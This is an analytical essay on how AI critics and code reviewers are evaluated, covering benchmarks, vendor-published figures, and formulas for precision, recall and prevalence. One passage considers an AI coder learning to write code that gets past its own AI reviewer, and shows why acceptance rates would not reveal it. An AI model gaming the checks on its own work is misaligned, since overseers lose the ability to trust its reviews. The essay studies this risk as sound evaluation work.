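One extra figure would settle the matter. If a publication gives F1, prevalence π and the share of items flagged q, then

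recall = F1 × (q + π) / (2π)

false-positive rate = (q − recall × π) / (1 − π)

Lin and colleagues give q for one model, Vicuna-13B, with two prompts. The model called 22.0% of the answers wrong when asked only for a verdict, and 4.8% when asked to analyse the answer first. Its F1 fell from 41.0% to 11.8%. By these formulas, recall fell from 29% to 6% and the false-positive rate from 14% to 3%, so the likelihood ratio was about 2 with both prompts. The second prompt made the model object much less often, but its objections were about equally informative.

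### What is lost when only the revised answer counts?

A critique can reach the correct verdict and still be poor, for example when a model correctly calls an answer wrong but gives a mistaken reason. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people assess critiques from the CriticBench of Lin and colleagues. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of cases, but about a third of the critiques with correct verdicts were poor.

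RealCritic has the model criticise a solution and then correct it, and checks only whether the final answer is right. Its 2,093 solutions cover eight sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and 1,044 of them (49.9%) are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. In January 2025, o1-mini scored 65.6%, Mistral Large 61.0% and GPT-4o 55.1%.

If w is the share of wrong solutions that the model repairs and b the share of correct ones that it breaks, the score is

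πw + (1 − π)(1 − b)

On a balanced set this equals 50% + (w − b)/2, so for o1-mini w exceeded b by about 31 percentage points. The benefit depends on how many solutions were correct to begin with. A model that repairs 40% of wrong solutions and breaks 9% of correct ones would raise the share of correct solutions from 50% to 65.5% on the balanced set, but would lower it from 90% to 85.9% on a set that was mostly correct already.

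Some models changed many correct answers to wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-72B started with half the answers right and ended with 26.8% right. It must have changed at least 46% of the correct answers to wrong ones, and more if it fixed any of the wrong ones. Tang and colleagues plot the two kinds of change separately, which is much more informative than the final accuracy alone.

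However, w and b still differ from recall and the false-positive rate. A model that finds an error but cannot fix it counts as having failed, so w depends on skill at solving the problem as well as skill at reviewing. A model can also ignore the given solution and solve the problem from scratch, a shortcut that Tang and colleagues tried to block with instructions and checks afterwards. On a correct solution, the model can make several false objections without penalty as long as its final answer is right, but a person reading the critique would have to deal with all of them. The method suits an automatic loop in which one model revises another's work, but it does not measure how many false alarms a human reader would face.

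### SPOT and "To Err Is Human"

Two studies of published papers appear to conflict sharply. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark built from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged, such as faulty proofs and duplicated figures. A model's finding counts as correct only if it matches the location and description of one of these errors. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested.

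*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports precision and recall for a GPT-5 checker for machine learning papers. The checker lists objective mistakes in one pass and removes doubtful findings in another. To measure precision, the researchers themselves judged every finding on 60 published papers. They measured recall on 90 mistakes they had planted in copies of five papers that team members had co-written.

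| | SPOT, o3 | *To Err Is Human*, GPT-5 checker |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 6.1% | 83.2% (263 of 316 findings) |
| Recall | 21.1% of acknowledged errors | 60.0% of planted mistakes |
| Findings per paper | about 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Errors that could count, per paper | 1.1 | every mistake the judges accepted (4.4) |

The 3.8 findings per paper follow from the precision and recall. A recall of 21.1% on 91 errors means about 19 correct findings, and a precision of 6.1% means those 19 were among about 315 findings in total.

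The difference in precision has little to do with how many papers contain errors. Every SPOT paper has one, and Bianchi and colleagues sampled only papers in which their checker had reported a potentially substantive mistake. This sampling probably inflated their precision only slightly. Across all 2,500 papers, the checker reported an average of 4.66 findings per paper. If 0.88 per paper were false, as in the sample, precision would still be 81%.

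What the two studies count as an error matters far more. Most of the mistakes in *To Err Is Human* were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference, while SPOT lists only errors that led to a correction or retraction. On SPOT, precision is

listed errors per paper × recall / findings per paper

so we can estimate what the GPT-5 checker's 316 findings would have scored under stricter rules.

| What counts as a correct finding | Precision |
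|---|---|
| Any mistake that the judges confirmed | 83.2% |
| Only mistakes that the judges called substantive (86) | 27.2% |
| Only 1.1 listed errors per paper, if the checker found all of them | 20.8% |
| Only 1.1 listed errors per paper, if it found 60% of them | 12.5% |
| For comparison: o3 on SPOT | 6.1% |

The same findings could therefore have had a precision of 83% or 12%, depending on the scoring rule. The two published figures differ by a factor of about 14, and the scoring rule could account for a factor of nearly 7. The remaining factor of 2 would come from the better system and from differences between the errors. This division is rough because the 60% recall was measured on planted mistakes, and recall on SPOT's errors could be higher or lower.

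These figures also don't show that most of o3's findings were correct. Son and colleagues treat their list of errors as complete, and experts who checked the findings of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two withdrawn papers confirmed only one error that was not on it, but two papers are too few to settle the question. If a tenth of o3's unmatched findings were real errors, its precision would be about 15%. To reach 83%, about four-fifths of them would have to be real. The 83.2% figure may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers were judging their own tool and, as OpenAI found with CriticGPT, people sometimes accept invented problems.

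Newer models find more of SPOT's errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science with faulty equations or proofs, which contain 29 errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and Google's tool, which uses the same model in many coordinated calls, found 89.7%. With only 29 errors, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 36% to 74% for the single call and 73% to 98% for the tool.

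Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the 21.1% from the original study, but that percentage covers all 91 errors, including duplicated figures. In the breakdown by category, o3 found none of the duplicated figures. It found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in at least one of four runs. The new test also used a more lenient grader. The progress is therefore probably real but smaller than the comparison suggests.

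They also do not report precision, although they explain why it matters. If a model lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical one, a person would have to check about 100 claims from ten runs to find one critical error. They suggest that arXiv, an online archive of research papers, could check submissions with such a tool. They calculate that a single call would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers. To judge the proposal, arXiv would also need to know how many false claims the tool makes about sound papers.

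The GPT-5 checker reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 published papers (99.2%). If 5% of the papers (125) had no mistakes, its specificity per paper would be at most 15%, because it passed only 19 papers in total. Whether this checker flags a paper therefore doesn't help readers decide which papers to read closely, even if most of the individual findings are right.

### Planted errors and unaltered copies

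In 2026, several researchers planted errors in papers to measure recall. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) did so in 74 papers from eight subject areas. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and published the number of findings as well as the number of errors caught:

| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Findings | Findings per paper that match no planted error |
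|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 18 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 10 |

(The last column assumes one finding for each error caught.) Litvak says the test does not measure precision, because the original papers had faults too and nobody checked the findings that didn't match a planted error. The counts still show how much more a reader would have to check. Moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5 with high reasoning would catch 19 more planted errors and produce 285 more findings, or 15 for each extra error. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed.

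In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints (15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning). They made three altered copies of each preprint, with at most four errors in each copy, and also included an unaltered copy. Their own system, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61.3% and 81.1%. Of the 11 earlier systems and benchmarks they compare, only one fully tested for false positives on clean papers.

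Zubeldia and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" below 10% for most of the 12 systems, but this is one minus precision: the share of flags on the unaltered copies that the judges found wrong. If a reviewer made ten claims about each paper and 10% were false, it would average one false claim per paper. If the errors were independent, about 65% of papers would receive at least one.

The judging has two other limitations. Another model first removed the tentative claims from each review, although a human reader would still have to consider them. The researchers also checked mathematical claims, which were the main source of false positives, with Skepthical's own mathematics module. This may favour Skepthical, because the module could make the same mistake in the review and in the check.

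### Which results let a reader recover recall and specificity?

The most direct method is to report separate rates for flawed and valid items. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a legal citation supports a claim. It reports recall on corrupted citations and the false-positive rate on valid ones. On court opinions, models found between 36.5% and 60.6% of the hardest corruptions, where the citation names the right case but the wrong page. A prompt that pointed the model to the text of the page raised both recall and the false-positive rate. From these two rates, a reader can calculate precision for any expected share of bad citations. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of expert-annotated solutions with and without flaws, also has the two groups needed to report both rates.

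| Benchmark or study | Correct items | What counts | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 34.7% | Naming the first wrong step or accepting the solution | At least e | Yes |
| CriticBench | 48.4% | F1 of the verdicts | Only if the share flagged is known | Only if the share flagged is known |
| RealCritic | 49.9% | Final answer after revision | No | No |
| SPOT | None | Matching a listed error | Yes, for listed errors | No |
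| *To Err Is Human* | None identified | Planted mistakes found; researchers' verdict on each finding | Yes, for planted mistakes | No |
| Litvak | None | Planted errors found | Yes, for planted errors | No |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 30 copies without planted errors | Planted errors found; verdict on each clear claim | Yes, for planted errors | No |
| *Is this Citation on Point?* | Includes valid citations | Verdict on each citation | Yes | Yes |

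For research papers, specificity per paper may be the wrong goal, because almost every paper contains some small mistake. A passage is a better unit. The design of Zubeldia and colleagues has 357 passages, each in two versions, one with a planted error and one without. A tester could compute recall as the share of altered passages a reviewer objects to, and the false-positive rate as the share of originals it objects to. Experts would need to check only the originals that drew an objection, in case some were already wrong.

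## What do figures from deployed reviewers show, and what do they omit?

A company that runs an AI reviewer on everyday work knows how often the reviewer comments and how people respond. It usually does not know which pull requests had defects, so it cannot calculate recall or specificity as it could on a benchmark.

OpenAI's account of its Codex reviewer is a good example. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues published these figures:

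| Figure | Share of what? |
|---|---|
| 36% received a comment | Pull requests written entirely by Codex cloud, OpenAI's coding agent |
| 46% led the author to change the code | Comments on those pull requests |
| 53% led the author to change the code | Comments on human-written pull requests |
| Over 80% were positive | Reactions that people left on comments |

The first figure is a flag rate, and the next two are acceptance rates. To calculate recall or specificity, a reader would also need to know how many of the other 64% of pull requests had defects the reviewer missed.

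Suppose that the reviewer wrote one comment on each pull request it flagged, and that authors changed the code exactly when the comment was right. Of 1,000 pull requests by Codex, it would have flagged 360, about 166 of them correctly. Recall could still be almost anything:

| Defective share of the 640 unflagged pull requests | Defects missed | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 77% |
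| 5% | 32 | 84% | 76% |
| 20% | 128 | 56% | 72% |
| 40% | 256 | 39% | 66% |

The same gap affects a safety question OpenAI raises. The model that writes Codex's code also reviews it, so it might learn to write code that gets past its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds actionable issues in Codex's code and in human code, and they say the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But if Codex wrote bugs that its reviewer could not detect, the reviewer would not comment on them, and the acceptance rate would not change. The flag rate might fall, but it would also fall if the code improved.

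The figures also depend on how strict OpenAI made the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues plot precision against recall for instructions ranging from "report only the most critical and certain problems" to "share as many findings as possible". GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole repository, did better on both measures than GPT-5. OpenAI chose a setting that favours precision because a reviewer can't prevent bugs if developers bypass it. Teams can choose a different balance in their own instructions. With the same model, a stricter instruction would probably raise the acceptance rate and lower the flag rate.

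### Does a code change mean that the comment was right?

Acceptance differs from precision in two ways. Authors ignore or postpone some correct comments, and they act on some wrong ones. If p is precision, x the share of correct comments that authors act on, and y the share of wrong comments that they act on, then

acceptance rate = px + (1 − p)y

An acceptance rate of 46% is consistent with a precision of 75% if authors act on 60% of correct comments and 5% of wrong ones, and with a precision of 27% if they act on 90% of correct comments and 30% of wrong ones. Martian's online precision, which counts suggestions that match a later fix, is ambiguous in the same way.

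There is some evidence about the correct comments that authors appear to ignore. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 open-source projects. They counted a comment as resolved if someone marked its thread as resolved on GitHub. The resolution rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

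They then read 470 discussions in which the author of the pull request had replied but the thread was still unresolved. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In another 25, the developer had postponed the change. Only 67 developers called the suggestion incorrect, although 112 said the code was intentional, which often implies that the suggestion was wrong. These replies may not be typical, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received a reply.

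Copilot's comments were resolved at a higher rate than Codex's, but this does not show that Copilot is right more often. Almost 89% of Codex's resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's were about documentation and alternative approaches. The best predictor of a comment being resolved was whether it contained a code suggestion that the developer could apply directly. A vendor could therefore get more comments resolved by making them easier to act on.

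Wrong comments can also lead to changes, particularly if another AI system makes the edits, as in Wynter's experiment. OpenAI notes that authors often use Codex to address its reviewer's comments.

A code change near a comment may have nothing to do with it. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject negative quantities but accepts them. If someone reformats the line, GitHub marks the reviewer's comment as outdated, but the bug is still there. Alenezi tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once its line has changed. The rule marked the problem as resolved in 73% of the program versions that still contained it. These were small artificial programs with constructed histories, so the result does not show how often this happens in real projects.

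Published rates vary widely with the tool and with how the rate is defined. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) used a language model to judge whether developers had addressed each comment from four early review tools that run automatically on GitHub. The share judged addressed ranged from 0.9% to 19.2%, compared with 60% for human comments.

Reactions are weaker evidence than code changes, because many people never react to a comment and those who do can be mistaken. In a talk about her and her colleagues' work, Trębacz said that she had several times thought a Codex comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after investigating for an hour that it was right. Judging comments was even harder for the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to do it, because they did not know the code.

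### What other companies publish

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) states that engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This would be an error rate only if engineers marked every wrong finding. If they marked only one in twenty wrong findings, up to 20% of all findings could be wrong. Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer had findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. It averaged 7.5 findings per large pull request and 0.5 per small one.

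Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) covers 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests, between 10 March and 9 April 2026. The system, which ran on several models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 1.2 findings per review. Cloudflare calls the system's accuracy impressive but reports no precision, recall or specificity. It is proudest that engineers overrode the system on only 0.6% of merge requests. But the system blocks a merge only for serious problems, so engineers can ignore other incorrect warnings without an override. Some overrides may also be unrelated to false alarms, because engineers can request one before the review starts, for example to ship an urgent fix.

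Datadog, a software company and OpenAI customer, measured something close to recall. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), Datadog ran Codex on past pull requests that had contributed to incidents. The engineers responsible for those incidents judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, or roughly 22%. That implies about 50 incidents and a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Human reviewers had let all of these changes through, so the defects were probably harder to catch than average. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague warning look more useful than it would have seemed at the time. Datadog tested only pull requests that had caused trouble, so the test did not measure false alarms.

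Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes a more recent OpenAI test in which Codex reviewed both changes that broke a project's own rules and harmless changes that it should have left alone. Codex made 98% of the required findings when given the rules in writing, compared with 58.3% in the control condition. Srikanth warns that broad rules can easily create noise but does not say how often Codex flagged the harmless changes.

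### The 98 pull requests that nobody merged

An independent study, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, April 2026), is much less favourable to AI reviewers than these companies are. It covers 3,109 pull requests from a dataset of AI-generated code. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

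To explain the difference, they examined the 98 closed but unmerged pull requests in the first group. For each, they calculated a signal ratio, the share of comments about critical or important matters. They identified these comments with a list of keywords for topics such as crashes, security, performance and maintainability, then checked the matches by hand.

| Signal ratio | Pull requests | Share |
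|---|---|---|
| 0–30% | 59 | 60.2% |
| 31–59% | 14 | 14.3% |
| 60–79% | 7 | 7.1% |
| 80–100% | 18 | 18.4% |

Twelve of the 13 automated reviewers had an average signal ratio below 60%. The exception had reviewed only one pull request. Copilot averaged 19.8% over 24 pull requests.

Chowdhury and colleagues did not calculate signal ratios for the 127 merged pull requests that had the same kind of review, so they cannot support their conclusion that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment. If 60% of those also fell into the lowest band, noise would not explain why projects abandoned the others. The ratios are also a poor guide to the reviewers' ordinary work, because they cover only abandoned pull requests. These may contain weak code, which gives a reviewer more serious faults to report, or they may be trivial changes with few faults to find.

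The lower merge rate is also hard to interpret. A maintainer who has no interest in a pull request may close it without commenting, which leaves only the automated reviewer's comments. And if a maintainer closes a pull request because the reviewer correctly reported a serious flaw, the review has succeeded.

The signal ratio measures what a comment is about, not whether it is correct, so it is not precision either. A false warning about a crash can count as signal, while a correct remark about a misspelt name counts as noise. Not all the reviewers were language models. The one with the most pull requests in the sample (36 of 98) posts alerts from GitHub's code scanner.

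### How precise does a reviewer need to be?

A team can work out the precision it needs from OpenAI's cost rule. Setting a comment's expected saving equal to its expected costs and solving for the probability that the comment is correct gives

break-even precision = (verification cost + false-alarm cost) / (saving + false-alarm cost)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes, and a correct comment saves an hour. A reviewer then saves time overall only if its precision is above 10/65, or about 15%. The example reviewer from earlier sections has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. When 10% of pull requests are defective, its precision is 47%, and it would save the team about 58 hours per 1,000 pull requests. When 2% are defective, its precision is 14%, and the team would lose 1 hour 40 minutes per 1,000. The reviewer breaks even when about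 2.2% of pull requests are defective.

Break-even precision depends heavily on how much time a correct comment saves. If it saves ten hours by preventing an outage, break-even precision is under 2%. If it saves only ten minutes, break-even precision is 67%. A team might therefore accept doubtful warnings about data loss but require near-certainty in comments about naming. Break-even precision also depends on how long comments take to check. If every comment took an hour to check, as some of Trębacz's did, and a correct one saved an hour, even a reviewer that was always right would only break even.

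The rule applies to each comment, so a reviewer's average precision can mislead a team deciding how strict to make it. Suppose a strict setting produces 10 correct comments and 2 false alarms, and a lenient one produces 14 correct comments and 40 false alarms. The lenient setting has a precision of 26%, well above the 15% break-even. But only 4 of its 42 additional comments (9.5%) are correct, so it would save the team 370 minutes, compared with 530 for the strict setting. The calculation also leaves out loss of trust. If false alarms make developers skim later comments, each one does more harm than the minutes it wastes.

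### How common are defects in ordinary pull requests?

Published estimates of prevalence vary, partly because researchers define "defective change" differently. The last column shows the precision the example reviewer would have at each prevalence.

| Project | What counts as defective | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | A merged pull request that the bug tracker links to a bug it introduced | 12.2% | 53% |
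| 14 Apache projects | A commit that an algorithm traces from a later bug fix | 26% | 74% |
| Qt | The same, with somewhat different filters | 8% | 41% |
| OpenStack | The same, with somewhat different filters | 13% | 54% |

The Firefox estimate comes from *RippleGUItester*, in which Su, Pradel and Chen (2026) counted 11,910 bug-introducing pull requests among the 97,347 that Firefox merged between May 2019 and the start of 2025, or 12.2%. They consider this estimate conservative because users never report some bugs and developers do not always link a reported bug to the change that caused it.

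The others come from *ApacheJIT* (Keshavarz and Nagappan, 2022), which cites the Qt and OpenStack figures from earlier research. For the Apache projects, Keshavarz and Nagappan used SZZ, the bug-tracing algorithm that Zeng and colleagues also used. SZZ tends to flag commits that introduced no bug, and they discarded about half of its 58,124 candidates as doubtful or unsuitable. They also left many bug-fixing commits out of the clean group, which raises the defective share. Prevalence ranged from 14% in the Camel project to 61% in Hive, so an average over projects may be of little use to a particular team.

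All of these estimates count defects that got past human review. An AI reviewer usually reviews a change earlier, when it still contains defects that people or tests would catch, so prevalence should be higher. But many defects that get past review are hard to see in the changed code. One Firefox fix to the address of the passwords page made the page open in the wrong window, but only when someone reached it from a pop-up. If the example reviewer caught 22% of such defects, as Codex did with Datadog's incidents, its precision at Firefox's prevalence would be 23% instead of 53%.

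A prevalence estimate also puts a limit on how good a published flag rate can be. If a reviewer flags more pull requests than there are defective ones, the excess must be false alarms:

false-positive rate ≥ (flag rate − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence)

Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests it had written. If 12.2% of those pull requests were defective, it must have flagged at least 27% of the clean ones. If 26% were defective, the minimum falls to about 14%. Both minimums assume that Codex's comments concern the same kinds of defect that the defect rates count, but some comments may have been correct remarks about smaller problems.

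### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A team that knows its reviewer's recall r and false-positive rate f can estimate its own prevalence π. The reviewer flags a share q = rπ + f(1 − π) of all pull requests, and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when a language model grades other models' answers, with r and f measured on a human-labelled sample.

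Suppose the example reviewer flags 12% of a team's pull requests. Prevalence is then (12% − 10%) / (80% − 10%), or about 2.9%. Precision is rπ/q, or about 19%, just above the 15% break-even.

This estimate is fragile, because it relies on the small difference between the flag rate and the false-positive rate. The table keeps the flag rate at 12% and recall at 80%:

| False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated precision | Defects expected in 300 unflagged pull requests |
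|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 62% | 6.4 |
| 8% | 5.6% | 37% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 2.9% | 19% | 1.9 |
| 11% | 1.4% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 12% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 13% | Below zero | Impossible | Impossible |

Recall matters much less. If it were 60% instead of 80%, estimated precision would rise only from 19% to 20%.

A false-positive rate of 10% measured on 500 clean items has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, which covers most of the table. The flag rate also has a margin of error, about 2 points with 1,000 pull requests, so even if r and f were known exactly, prevalence could be anywhere from 0% to 5.7%. With 10,000 pull requests, the range narrows to 1.9–3.8%.

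Medical researchers have met these problems in surveys of infection. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the estimator often gives negative prevalences and treats the test's error rates as if they were known exactly. Replacing negative estimates with zero introduces an upward bias, because it corrects estimates that are far too low but not those that are far too high. In simulations, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the resulting estimates were too high on average when prevalence was at most 5% and specificity at most 95%. The example reviewer, with a specificity of 90%, is in that range whenever defects are rare.

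The estimator fails completely when r equals f, because the flags then carry no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it is already unstable when the difference between them, Youden's index, is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that monitored AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in one batch. No correction can recover the true rate of problems from zero flags. A low flag rate may mean that the work is good or that the reviewer cannot detect its problems.

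### Checking the pull requests that the reviewer passed

A team can test its estimate by having people review a random sample of unflagged pull requests. If recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 10%, a sample of 300 should contain about two defective pull requests, as the table shows. Finding six would be surprising, with a probability of about 1.5%.

However, six defects would not reveal which assumption was wrong. They would fit a false-positive rate of 5%, with a precision of 62%, or a lower recall with the false-positive rate still at 10%. To tell these apart, the team also has to check the flags. Suppose it examines all 120 flagged pull requests out of 1,000 and confirms 23, a precision of 19%. It can then estimate everything else:

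| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed | 880 × 6/300 | about 18 |
| Prevalence | (23 + 18) / 1,000 | 4.1% |
| Recall | 23 / (23 + 18) | 57% |
| False-positive rate | 97 / (1,000 − 41) | 10.1% |

In this example, precision was as predicted, but the reviewer missed many more defects than expected from its benchmark recall of 80%. The recall estimate is still rough, because the 95% interval for six defects in 300 is about 0.7% to 4.3%, which corresponds to a recall from 78% down to 38%. If the team had found no defects in the sample, it could have said with 95% confidence that recall was above about 72%.

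Unflagged pull requests are also harder to check than flagged ones, because the auditor has no comment showing where to look. If the auditors found only half of the defects in their sample, the reviewer really missed about 35 and its recall was 40%. The team can look for the overlooked defects by tracking the sampled pull requests for several months and counting any bugs that users or developers trace back to them.
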